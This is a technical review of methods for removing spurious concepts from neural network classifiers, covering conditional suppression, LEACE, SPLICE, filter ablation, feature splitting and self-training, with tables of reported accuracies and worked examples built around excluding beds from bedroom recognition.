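Bareeva and colleagues propose Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC), which applies the correction only when an image meets a chosen condition. The network first classifies the image as usual. If the image meets the condition, the later layers run again on the corrected activations. Otherwise, the network keeps its original classification.

The main example is a network that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the direction for stripes, so suppressing hurdles everywhere could make the network mistake zebras for horses. A user could instead suppress hurdles only when the network classifies an image as a horse.

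The experiments tested three conditions for applying the exclusion: the network predicts a class that the user has linked to the concept, a linear classifier detects the concept in the activations, or both. The linear classifiers' accuracy on held-out images ranged from 88.6% to 100%. The paper also suggests, but does not test, other conditions, such as that the concept contributed to the prediction, or that an expert who inspects the explanation asks for a correction.

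Besides the green box, the researchers tested a set of ten bird classes with planted shortcuts. They placed ten background objects, such as coloured shapes, in half the training images of class 0 and in no other class. Classes 0 to 3 differed only in their beaks, so the objects were a useful clue for class 0. The researchers compared three convolutional networks on both the green box and the background objects. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

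| Network | Test images | No correction | Suppress always | Suppress if class predicted | Suppress if object detected | Suppress if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean (ten shortcuts) | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-18 | With shortcuts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Clean (green box) | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| ResNet-18 | With green box | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
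| VGG-16 | Clean (ten shortcuts) | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| VGG-16 | With shortcuts | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | Clean (green box) | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| VGG-16 | With green box | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean (ten shortcuts) | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | With shortcuts | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
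| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean (green box) | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | With green box | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

With ten shortcuts, suppressing the objects in every image left the networks almost unable to tell clean birds apart. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6%. It still classified every image with shortcuts correctly, but all of those belong to class 0, so these results are consistent with the network assigning every bird to class 0. The correction itself probably caused this, because the researchers used class 0 birds as their examples without the objects. The formula therefore gave every bird the average class 0 value along ten directions, some of which the network needed to tell the classes apart. When the researchers suppressed the objects only in images that met both conditions, accuracy on clean images returned to 93.3%.

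The effect of each condition is clearer with the green box. ResNet-18 with constant suppression was right on 40.1% of clean birds, which is consistent with a network that always answers "class 0". Linking the suppression to class 1 didn't help, because every clean bird of class 1 triggered it and was then classified as class 0. Requiring the detector to find a box before suppressing raised accuracy on clean birds to 97.6%. Accuracy on birds with the box was 97.0%, compared with 12.1% before any correction.

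That was the only network in which the method repaired the fault. With both conditions, VGG-16 correctly classified 98.8% of clean birds and 27.3% of birds with the box, the same as without correction. Suppression in this network seems to have pushed every bird towards class 1. Under the class condition, it acted only on birds that the network already placed in class 1, so it changed no answers. The share of the network's evidence that an explanation method traced to the box still fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, even though the network's decisions didn't improve.

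EfficientNet-B0 failed in another way on the ten shortcuts. With both conditions, its accuracy fell by only about three points on clean birds, but from 97.0% to 1.5% on birds with shortcuts. These birds still had the beak that identifies class 0. The network had apparently not learned to recognise the class from the beak alone, and suppressing the objects did not train it to.

### The results on skin lesions

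The skin photographs are a more realistic test because three of the shortcuts occur naturally. Plasters, marks from a skin marker and reflections each tend to appear with one or two of the eight diagnoses. Bareeva and colleagues also made a version of the test set with a reflection in every image, to measure how well each correction protects the network when a misleading concept is always present.

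| Network | Test images | No correction | Suppress always | Suppress if class predicted | Suppress if shortcut detected | Suppress if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Natural shortcut | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Reflection added | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
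| VGG-16 | Natural shortcut | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| VGG-16 | Reflection added | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Natural shortcut | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection added | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

On clean images, the narrower exclusion again avoided nearly all the accuracy loss. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 51.5% when the researchers suppressed all three shortcuts everywhere, but only to 84.4% when they applied both conditions. The 51.5% overstates how well the network performed. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was only 8.5%. If that score is an average over the eight diagnoses, a network that gave every patient the most common diagnosis would get about the same accuracy and F1 score.

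The conditions protected clean images partly by applying the correction less often, which also limited the repair. When every image had an added reflection, VGG-16 was right 56.8% of the time with constant suppression but only 27.4% with both conditions. With the class condition alone, it was right 47.7% of the time, so the detector must have missed many of the added reflections, even though it was 93.4% accurate on held-out images. A user therefore has to decide whether it is worse to suppress a useful feature or to leave a shortcut uncorrected.

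EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on photographs with natural shortcuts also fell, from 83.9% to 58.9% with both conditions. Part of the original accuracy may have come from the shortcuts, since they tend to accompany the right diagnosis. Suppression may also have damaged real evidence, because a correction applied at the right time can still remove the wrong features. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that one direction may not capture everything the network uses to detect a shortcut.

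### Why concept detectors pick up other features

Reactive correction leaves the concept direction unchanged. A better direction could reduce the damage to the corrected images, but finding one is difficult even under favourable conditions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear detector can rely on other features even when the concept's own features are enough to detect it perfectly.

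This happens because common training methods tend to produce the boundary with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose a layer has one feature for beds and one for nightstands, each positive when the object seems present and negative when it does not. Two photographs with beds lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without lie at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The bed feature alone separates the two pairs with a margin of 1. Weighting both features equally gives a margin of about 1.4, so training tends to produce a detector that uses both, although the nightstand feature does not improve its accuracy.

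INLP, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the same flaw. It trains a linear detector for the concept, removes the direction the detector uses, and repeats this on what remains until no detector can find the concept. In the example, the first step moves the photographs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), and the other two to (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The information about beds and nightstands is now mixed, so neither can be removed without the other. A second detector can still partly tell the photographs apart, and removing its direction moves all four to (0, 0), which erases the nightstand information too.

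Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that classify text. As the correlation between the concept and the task increased, INLP removed more of the task's features, until the classifier did no better than guessing. When they applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept, the classifiers became less accurate or began to use it. A drop in accuracy after INLP therefore doesn't show that the network had relied on the concept.

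### Erasing a concept while preserving the label

LEACE, from Belrose and colleagues in 2023, removes the concept in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. It relies on the covariance between the activations and the concept, which records how much each activation tends to rise when the concept is present. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is an arrow from the average activations without it to the average with it. Call the arrow c. LEACE looks for a linear transformation P that minimises the average squared distance between P a and a, subject to

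P c = 0

Once this holds, no linear classifier can predict the concept better with the activations than without them. The solution rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the component along c, and then reverses the rescaling.

The smallest change to the activations isn't always the least harmful. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition that protects features related to the class. If t is the covariance between the activations and the class label, their method, SPLICE, requires

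P c = 0 and P t = t

and then changes the activations as little as these conditions allow.

Suppose that, after the rescaling, c points along (1, 0) and t along (3, 4). LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero, so t becomes (0, 4) and keeps 64% of its squared length. SPLICE instead replaces the first coordinate with three quarters of the second, which leaves t unchanged and still reduces c to zero.

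Holstege and colleagues measured this effect on a language model that used short biographies to decide whether someone was a professor. They selected training biographies so that 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors, then excluded gender from the model's last layer. LEACE preserved 7% of the squared length of t, and SAL, which projects straight along c, preserved 0.1%. For a concept that is either present or absent, SAL makes the same kind of projection as P-ClArC does with a direction taken from average activations. SPLICE preserved all of t by design. It was also more accurate than the other two methods on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, and its advantage grew with the correlation between the two in the training data.

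Preserving t does not create new information, however. In the example, LEACE and SPLICE both keep the second number, but LEACE writes the result as (0, 4) and SPLICE writes it as (3, 4). A new final layer can adjust its weights to either version. Holstege and colleagues prove that erasure methods that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear final layer then trains without a penalty on large weights. SPLICE can therefore help when the final layer stays fixed, or when it retrains with such a penalty, which makes weak signals harder to recover.

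Even then, the benefit depends on the strength of the correlation. On the full collection of biographies, with 28 professions and less extreme imbalances, the original model's accuracy was 81.3%. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after LEACE or SPLICE. After retraining, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

A test on language models also shows that protecting t doesn't necessarily preserve the model's behaviour. The aim was for Llama 2 7B to choose between "he" and "she" from facts, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress", and to ignore stereotypes about jobs such as plumbing. Originally, a one-unit rise in a job's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. LEACE reduced this multiplier to 12.1, while SPLICE raised it to 24.3, making the model rely on factual information much more than it had originally. Both methods largely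 removed the effect of stereotypes.

SPLICE's only experiment with images removed the concept of smiling from the pixels of small grey portraits while protecting the concept of glasses. The portraits were selected so that smiling people usually wore glasses and others usually didn't. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without. The experiment shows what SPLICE protects, but it includes no accuracies, so it doesn't show how much a classifier gains.

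*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that was tested more fully on images. The method searches for the directions of the concept and the class at the same time, and requires the two sets to be perpendicular. It removes a direction only if that direction predicts the concept better than guessing and better than it predicts the class. The second condition is meant to spare features such as a cow's horns, which can predict a grassy background but are better evidence of a cow.

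They applied this method to a ResNet-50 that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the excluded concept, and to another that recognised blond hair, with gender excluded. On test images without the usual correlation, the joint method was more accurate than INLP and LEACE, especially when the training correlation was strong. After INLP or LEACE, the networks did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. This suggests that the correction had reversed the bias, so the network treated land as evidence against a landbird. The joint method also lost accuracy as the correlation increased, though less than the others. Unlike LEACE and SPLICE, it doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept.

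### Separating correlated directions

When the threatened feature is another concept that the user can name, such as lamps, it is possible to separate the two directions before suppressing either. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* fits many concept directions together and adds a penalty for overlap:

L = L_CAV + α ‖C Cᵀ − I‖²

Here L_CAV measures how well the directions fit their concepts, each row of C is one direction, and I is the identity matrix. If the directions have length 1, C Cᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. A bed direction and a lamp direction with a similarity of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6², or 0.72, to the penalty. Perpendicular directions add nothing. The user can give chosen pairs extra weight.

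The weight α has to be small enough that the directions still represent their concepts. With 40 facial features in the CelebA photographs, values between 0.0001 and 1 made the directions almost perpendicular, and on average they still detected the features as well as before. Larger values made detection much worse. The effect varied between concepts, with the direction for "pale skin" becoming a better detector and the one for "young" losing the most accuracy.

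One experiment tested whether separating concept directions reduces collateral damage from P-ClArC. The researchers trained a VGG-16 network to recognise blond hair, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so that the timestamp and box directions would overlap. Suppressing the original timestamp direction slightly improved accuracy on images with a timestamp but markedly lowered it on clean images. When they suppressed the separated direction instead, the network performed well on both.

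This test favours the method because the images contained many examples of each object without the other. Beds and lamps also occur apart often enough for a user to separate them, since most living rooms have lamps and no bed, but beds and bedrooms seldom occur apart.

### When the bed is the evidence

These methods can help when another class needs the excluded concept. Suppose a classifier mistakes furniture shops for hospital wards because it has learned to associate beds with wards. A user could suppress beds only when the network predicts "hospital ward", without changing its bedroom predictions. The methods can also keep an exclusion of beds from suppressing lamps and nightstands.

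If beds are excluded as evidence for bedrooms, reactive correction would act whenever the network answers "bedroom" and the detector finds a bed. Most bedroom photographs show a bed and would meet both conditions once the network had recognised the room, so for them reactive correction would be the same as constant suppression. A hospital ward that the network mistakes for a bedroom also meets both conditions, so they can't separate the mistake from the correct answers. An expert could tell the two apart, but would then be doing the classification for the network.

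Preserving the label runs into a similar conflict. If every bedroom in the training images had a bed and no other room did, c and t would be the same arrow. SPLICE would have to turn that arrow into zero and also leave it unchanged. This is impossible, and SPLICE's theorem excludes the case. If the arrows differed slightly, a solution would exist, but it would depend on the few photographs that show a bed outside a bedroom or a bedroom without a bed. With c along (1, 0) and t along (20, 1), SPLICE would produce 20 units of the first number for every unit of the second, and magnify any noise in the second by the same factor.

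Separating the bed direction from the direction that the network uses for bedrooms would not help either. By the earlier formula, suppression changes a class score by −(w · v) [v · (a − z)]. If the bed direction v is perpendicular to the bedroom weights w, the bedroom score doesn't change. Suppression then doesn't reduce accuracy, but the network's answer still depends on the bed as much as before.

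The user can still make sure that only the bed disappears. In the layer with two filters, a perfectly separated bed direction would run along the bedclothes axis. Suppressing it would move a typical photograph with a bed from (4, 3) to (1, 3) without changing its lamp activity. But a living room with the same lamps and no bed also lies at (1, 3), so this layer would not distinguish the two rooms.

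## Whether other cues can take the place of the excluded concept

When a network cannot use beds to recognize a bedroom, the accuracy it loses depends on how well nightstands, pillows and other cues identify the room. Several tests can give a user a partial estimate of this loss before retraining.

### Switching off filters

The most direct test disables the filters that respond to a concept and measures what the network can still do. Bau and colleagues, who matched filters with object outlines, ran such tests on VGG-16. They set the output of chosen filters in the last convolutional layer to zero, without changing or retraining the rest of the network. They measured how well the network distinguished one class of scene from all the others on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%.

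The four filters whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off all four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, which erased more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. With the 20 most important filters off, accuracy was 53.5%, but with only those 20 on and the other 492 off, it was still 77.7%. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

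This kind of damage barely shows in overall accuracy. Without the 20 ski resort filters, the network's accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. If every class has the same number of test images, misclassifying every ski resort would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. This may explain an earlier finding, cited in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing filters selective for one class did no more harm to overall accuracy than removing other filters. For a user who excludes beds, accuracy on bedrooms is therefore a better measure of the damage than overall accuracy.

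Bau and colleagues chose the filters by how much removing them lowered accuracy, not by concept. The 20 filters for a class can respond to several kinds of evidence, such as snow and houses, so their importance doesn't show that any single concept is essential. To test whether beds are essential, a user would switch off the filters that match bed outlines. A small drop in accuracy could then mean that the network can identify the room from other objects, or that other filters still respond to parts of the bed.

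Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, instead choose filters by their relevance to a class. Their method, CoReX, passes the class's score back through the network, dividing it among the filters in proportion to what each contributed. If two filters add 3 points and 1 point to a score of 4, they receive relevance values of 3 and 1. CoReX then masks relevant or irrelevant filters and tests how well the network classifies without them. Computing the relevance values takes only a backward pass, whereas Bau and colleagues had to remove each filter in turn. But a filter can contribute a great deal and still be replaceable. If the first filter responds to beds and the second to nightstands, the values don't show whether the nightstand alone would have been enough to identify the class.

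### Erasing the object from the photograph

A user can also leave the network unchanged, erase the bed from the photograph, and see whether the network's answer changes. Shetty and colleagues used object removal to test classifiers in 2019, and an earlier test of this type was the experiment in which beds remained in 87% of minimal images. The user doesn't need to know which filters respond to beds, because erasing the bed removes its pixels from every filter's input.

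However, the edit itself can affect the result. A grey rectangle where the bed stood is unlike anything in the training images, and the network may fail because of the rectangle. A program that fills the gap with plausible floor and wall avoids this problem, but it may also remove the pillows, or turn the bedroom into a convincing picture of an empty living room that even a person could not recognize as a bedroom.

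Comparing unedited photographs avoids these problems. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, measure how strongly a network's recognition of a category *b* depends on a companion *c* with the ratio

bias(b, c) = (average probability of b in images with b and c) / (average probability of b in images with b but not c)

If a network gives "bedroom" an average probability of 0.9 on bedrooms with a visible bed and 0.3 on bedrooms without one, the ratio is 3. The measure is asymmetric, since recognising skis may depend heavily on the presence of a person even though people are easy to recognise without skis.

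The ratio depends on the network as well as the photographs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the procedure from the published description and looked for the 20 most biased categories in each of three datasets. Their lists included 18 of the original 20 in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, but only 10 of 20 in DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. Photographs with and without the context can also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues observed that photographs of a skateboard without a person show it from more varied angles than photographs with one. A bedroom photograph without a bed may be a close-up of a desk, which would be hard to classify even for a network that ignored beds.

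### Deleting a named concept

Concept bottleneck models make it easier to delete a concept because they classify an image from its scores on a list of concepts. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) builds this list from the training images. A segmentation model cuts regions out of the images, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, turns each region into a vector. The method groups similar vectors into clusters, typically 2,048, and treats the centre of each cluster as a concept. An image's score on a concept measures how far the image's CLIP vector points in the concept's direction, and a single linear layer turns the scores into a class.

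To exclude stones from a classifier of 200 bird species, Prasse and colleagues converted the word "stone" into a CLIP vector, deleted every concept too similar to it, and retrained the linear layer. Accuracy was 81.8% before and after. When they deleted concepts related to gulls instead, accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

Because this test includes retraining, it addresses more directly than filter removal whether other cues can replace the concept. The result for stones is unsurprising, since identifying a bird rarely depends on the stone it stands on. Gull concepts should matter more for recognising gulls, but only a few of the 200 species are gulls, so overall accuracy could change little even if accuracy on gulls fell.

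The deletion may also have removed less information than it seems to. The network that produces the image vectors stayed frozen, and all the remaining scores come from those vectors. If the remaining concepts outnumber the entries in a vector and point in enough different directions, their scores preserve everything in it, including any information about stones. The linear layer could then use that information through the other concepts' scores.

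OpenCBM, which Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, describe, allows deletion without retraining. They trained a ResNet-18 so that its activations matched CLIP's vectors, which lets a text vector serve as a direction in the network's last layer. To delete a concept with vector *t*, they change the weights *v* of each class to

v′ = v − γt

and choose γ so that γt comes as close as possible to v. If v is (3, 4) and t is (1, 0), γ is 3 and the new weights are (0, 4). The class score no longer responds to movement along t.

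Tan and colleagues deleted the name of each of the 200 bird species in turn. On average over three trained networks, accuracy on the deleted species fell in about 174 cases. This count includes losses of any size, and a species name covers many visual features, so we can learn little from it about a single feature such as a wing pattern. Deleting "Sooty Albatross" greatly reduced accuracy on that species, but it also raised accuracy on some other species and lowered it on others.

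Tan and colleagues also rebuilt the classifier from random selections of a large list of concepts. Accuracy was 44.1% with 5% of the list, 80.3% with 10%, and 82.9% with 20%, close to the complete classifier's 83.3%. They conclude that the list contains redundancy. But the method fits the amount of each concept to reproduce the original weights as closely as possible, and enough different vectors can reproduce almost any weights, whatever concepts they are named after. So the result doesn't show that a bird has five interchangeable sets of visible features.

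A related procedure could help a user look for substitutes. It takes the part of a class's weights that the current concepts do not explain, finds the concept whose vector is most similar to that part, subtracts that concept and repeats. For the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, it returned "tree" from one list and "melodious song" from another. A user would have to check each result against the images, because some concepts, such as a song, cannot appear in a photograph.

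### Why a fixed network overstates the loss

Testing a network without retraining it measures how much its current weights depend on the concept. The network learned these weights while the concept was available, so it may make poor use of other cues.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example of bedrooms and bathrooms, a classifier that used only beds was right 95% of the time, and one that used only nightstands was right 81% of the time. Suppose a trained network gives a room 6 points for a bed and 1 for a nightstand, and answers "bedroom" when the total exceeds 3, so that only beds decide the answer. With its bed filter off, no room can score more than 1 point, so the network classifies every room as a bathroom and is right 50% of the time. Retraining could lower the threshold to 0.5, and the nightstands would then bring accuracy up to 81%. Losing the bed filter therefore lowers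 accuracy by 45 points in the fixed network, but by only 14 after retraining.

Retraining without the bed filter could leave all the other weights unchanged, so the best possible solution fits the training images at least as well as the network did with the filter simply switched off. Actual training may not find that solution, and accuracy on new images can differ, but a large drop in accuracy before retraining is still only weak evidence that a concept is essential.

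Accuracy that recovers after retraining can overstate how well other cues replace the excluded concept. Bau and colleagues note that studies of network compression removed many filters and regained the overall accuracy by retraining, but the remaining filters can relearn the lost concept in the process. If a user deletes the bed filters and retrains on ordinary photographs, the network may recover because it has learned to use nightstands or because other filters have learned to detect beds. Retraining shows whether other cues are enough only if something prevents the network from using beds while it retrains.

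### Training on photographs without the object

One way to keep the network from using the bed is to erase it from the training photographs and keep the label "bedroom". This also removes an obstacle to learning substitutes. In the earlier example, the error was only 0.05 with the bed visible, so the weight on a nightstand filter could grow only slowly. If the network gives "bedroom" a probability of only 0.3 for the same photograph without the bed, the error is 0.7 and the weight grows 14 times as fast.

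The edited photographs need controls, because if only bedrooms contain a patch that a program has filled in, the network can learn to recognise the patch. Erasing tables from living rooms and cabinets from kitchens would make such patches uninformative. The edits must also leave the nightstand unchanged, since Alavi's analysis showed how faulty edits can make a network rely more on the remaining shortcuts. Edited copies worked well in Delzer and Bender's comparison, but the concepts there were not essential.

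A simpler method discards the photographs in which the class and the concept appear together, instead of editing them. Singh and colleagues tested this on COCO-Stuff, where the network has to list everything in a scene. The network got better at recognising objects without their usual companions, but its score on objects with their companions fell from 66.2 to 28.7. When Kim and colleagues replicated the experiment, that score fell only from 65.0 to 59.6. Because the two results differ so much, the original figure is poor evidence that other cues cannot replace the companions.

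Discarding photographs also shrinks the training set, which makes it hard to separate the effect of losing a cue from the effect of losing data. In the replication, it removed 29,332 of 82,783 training images. The share removed would be far larger for bedrooms. If 12% of bedroom photographs lack a visible bed, as in Greene's collection, a training set of 4,000 bedrooms would shrink to 480.

### Learning a class without its usual companion

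Singh and colleagues developed feature splitting to teach a network to recognise an object when it appears on its own, without discarding any photographs. They use skis as an example. By the replication's count, the COCO-Stuff training set has 2,180 images with skis and a person and 29 with skis but no person. An ordinary network can therefore do well by treating people as evidence for skis.

The method starts with a trained ResNet-50, whose last layer before the output describes an image with 2,048 numbers. It divides these into two halves, x₁ and x₂, so that the score of a class becomes

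score = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

When a training image shows skis with a person, the network learns as usual from both halves. When it shows skis alone, the method replaces x₂ with its average over the last ten batches and keeps w₂ fixed. The network can then reduce its error on that image only through x₁, which pushes this half towards features of the skis themselves.

Such images are rare, so they also get more weight in the loss. The weight is the square root of the ratio of images with the companion to images without it, subject to a minimum. For skis it is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7. At test time the network uses both halves for every image, so it can still use a person as evidence for skis.

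Singh and colleagues compared this with a penalty on overlapping evidence. A class activation map shows which regions of an image raise a class's score. The penalty multiplies the maps for skis and person position by position and sums the products, so it grows when the network uses the same region for both. This is closer to exclusion, because it discourages the network from using the person to recognize the skis.

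The table shows results for the 20 most biased categories in each dataset, with the companion absent and present. The scores for COCO-Stuff and for Animals with Attributes, where the network recognises features such as spots, are mean average precision, which is 100 when the network ranks every image that contains a category above every image that does not. For DeepFashion, the score is the percentage of images with a given attribute for which the network includes that attribute in its top three guesses.

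| Dataset and method | Companion absent, original | Companion absent, replication | Companion present, original | Companion present, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff, ordinary training | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| COCO-Stuff, shared images discarded | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |
| COCO-Stuff, tenfold weight on rare images | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| COCO-Stuff, overlap penalty | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
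| COCO-Stuff, feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| DeepFashion, ordinary training | 4.9 | 7.0 | 17.8 | 22.8 |
| DeepFashion, tenfold weight on rare images | – | 29.5 | – | 43.6 |
| DeepFashion, feature splitting | 9.2 | 12.2 | 20.1 | 27.1 |
| Animals with Attributes, ordinary training | 19.4 | 19.5 | 72.2 | 69.0 |
| Animals with Attributes, feature splitting | 20.8 | 19.2 | 72.8 | 68.6 |

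On COCO-Stuff, feature splitting raised the score on images without the companion by about four points in both studies and lowered it by only 0.2 points on images with the companion. The overlap penalty produced a smaller gain on images without the companion and a loss of about one point on images with it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents the network from using useful information in the area around the companion.

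The gap between the two conditions is harder to interpret than the differences between methods, because average precision depends on how rare the correct images are. The test set has 9 images of skis alone and 984 of skis with a person, each mixed with 39,511 images without skis. A random ranking would score about 0.02 for skis alone and 2.4 for skis with a person. Part of the drop from 66.2 to 24.5 therefore comes from this difference in rarity rather than from any dependence on companions. Singh and colleagues report a gain of 24.2 points for skis alone, but with nine images a few changes in rank can produce a gain of that size.

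The replication also showed that feature splitting and the extra weight worked only in combination. On COCO-Stuff objects without companions, splitting alone scored 23.6, slightly below ordinary training, and the weight alone scored 24.0. On DeepFashion, multiplying the loss on rare images by ten was far better than splitting in both conditions, although it slightly lowered recall over all 250 attributes. On Animals with Attributes, splitting did not help until Kim and colleagues gave the first part 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers, and they found no general rule for choosing the size.

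Splitting also helped when Singh and colleagues tested their COCO-Stuff networks, without further training, on UnRel, a separate collection of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. On the three categories that could be compared, splitting raised the score from 42.0 to 52.1, and in the replication from 43.0 to 49.9.

These results show that a network can learn to recognise an object without the thing it usually appears with, even from few examples. But the object itself remained in the picture in every case. Skis can be recognised whether or not someone is wearing them, but what remains of a bedroom without its bed may not be enough to identify the room.

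Feature splitting could still help with bedrooms if the bed were treated as the companion. In a training set with 3,520 bedrooms that show a bed and 480 that do not, the formula gives each of the 480 a weight of about 2.7. One half of the features would learn to recognise bedrooms from whatever those 480 photographs contain. The network would still use beds when they are present, so a user who wants to exclude them would need to add a penalty or discard the other half of the features.

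### Learning from the network that used the concept

Robust self-training takes its substitutes from a network that still has the excluded feature. Khani and Liang use it in four steps.

1. Train a full model on the labelled examples, with the spurious feature as an input.
2. Let the full model label a large set of unlabelled examples, again with the spurious feature.
3. Train a new model on both sets without the spurious feature.
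4. Discard the full model and use only the new one.

The new model minimises the sum of its error on the true labels, its disagreement with the full model on the unlabelled examples, and a penalty on complexity. Two constants weight the second and third terms.

Their example with one training case shows why this can work. The spurious feature was s = z₁ + αz₂, the full model predicted z₁ + s, and the core model ignored z₂, whose correct weight is 2. Suppose α is 2 and an unlabelled example has z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1. Then s is 2, the full model predicts 2, and the new model learns the correct weight for z₂. If nightstands are missing from the labelled photographs, the new network can learn about them in the same way, from unlabelled rooms in which the first network recognised the bed.

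The new model also reproduces the full model's mistakes. If α is −1, the full model predicts −1 for the same example, and the new model learns a weight of −1. Khani and Liang prove that, in linear regression without noise and with enough varied unlabelled examples, the two models make identical predictions.

The image experiments used an additional 50,000 unlabelled images. In the lipstick task, overall accuracy had fallen by one point without the earrings label, and self-training recovered 0.7 of that point. The table shows the percentage of people with and without earrings who were classified correctly, calculated from the paper's subgroup results, weighted by size.

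| Model | With earrings | Without earrings | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84.1 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Core model | 79.7 | 83.1 | 82.5 |
| Core model with self-training | 80.5 | 83.9 | 83.2 |

Nearly all the loss was on people with earrings, for whom accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Self-training recovered less than one of these points. The rest of its improvement came from people without earrings, for whom the self-trained model was slightly more accurate than the full model. Self-training therefore raised average accuracy but did not replace most of what the earrings label had contributed for people with earrings.

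The self-trained model's accuracy is 83.2% regardless of the earrings label, because the model doesn't receive the label. The full model reaches only 66.7% on the stricter measure of accuracy that holds regardless of the label.

However, the photographs still showed the earrings. The digit pairs, in which the right-hand digit was the spurious clue, show why this matters. On pairs of different digits, self-training lowered the core model's accuracy from 64.1% to 56.7%, close to the full model's 53.4%. The right-hand digit was still in the image, so the self-trained model could learn to rely on it as the full model did, without receiving the label.

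Self-training would have the same problem if it were applied unchanged to bedrooms. The first network would recognise bedrooms by their beds, and the second would learn to do so too, because the beds are in the photographs. A suitable version would show the first network the whole photograph and the second a copy with the bed erased. The second network would then have to connect the answer "bedroom" with the nightstand, the wardrobe or the curtains, and the edited copy would need to contain enough evidence for this. In Khani and Liang's experiment on comments, which replaced the spurious words themselves, self-training raised accuracy only from 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with 90.1% for the full model.

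### Rewarding desired concepts

A user who already knows a good substitute can reward the network for using it. The reward in NeSyBiCor was too weak to help much with kitchens, but a stronger one might produce better filters for nightstands. However, 38% of Greene's bedrooms have no nightstand, and a network that depends on that one object would fail on them. Rewarding several objects that do not always appear together, such as nightstands, wardrobes and dressing tables, would cover more rooms.

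### An experiment with beds

None of these studies trained a bedroom classifier without beds. The experiment would need to include classes likely to be confused with bedrooms, such as living rooms, hotel lobbies and hospital wards. If the only other classes were bathrooms and kitchens, a network could recognise bedrooms by the absence of sinks and ovens.

Researchers could train the same network with no penalty on beds and with penalties of several strengths, for instance a tenth of the NeSyBiCor weight, the same weight and ten times that weight. They would train each version several times and measure the accuracy of its own final layers, not only that of extracted rules. Three further networks would help explain any loss:

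- one that trains for equally long without a penalty, to show the effect of extra training
- one with an equally strong penalty on an unimportant object, to show how much damage the penalty does by itself
- one that trains on photographs with the beds erased, and with other objects erased from the other rooms, to estimate how much the remaining evidence is worth

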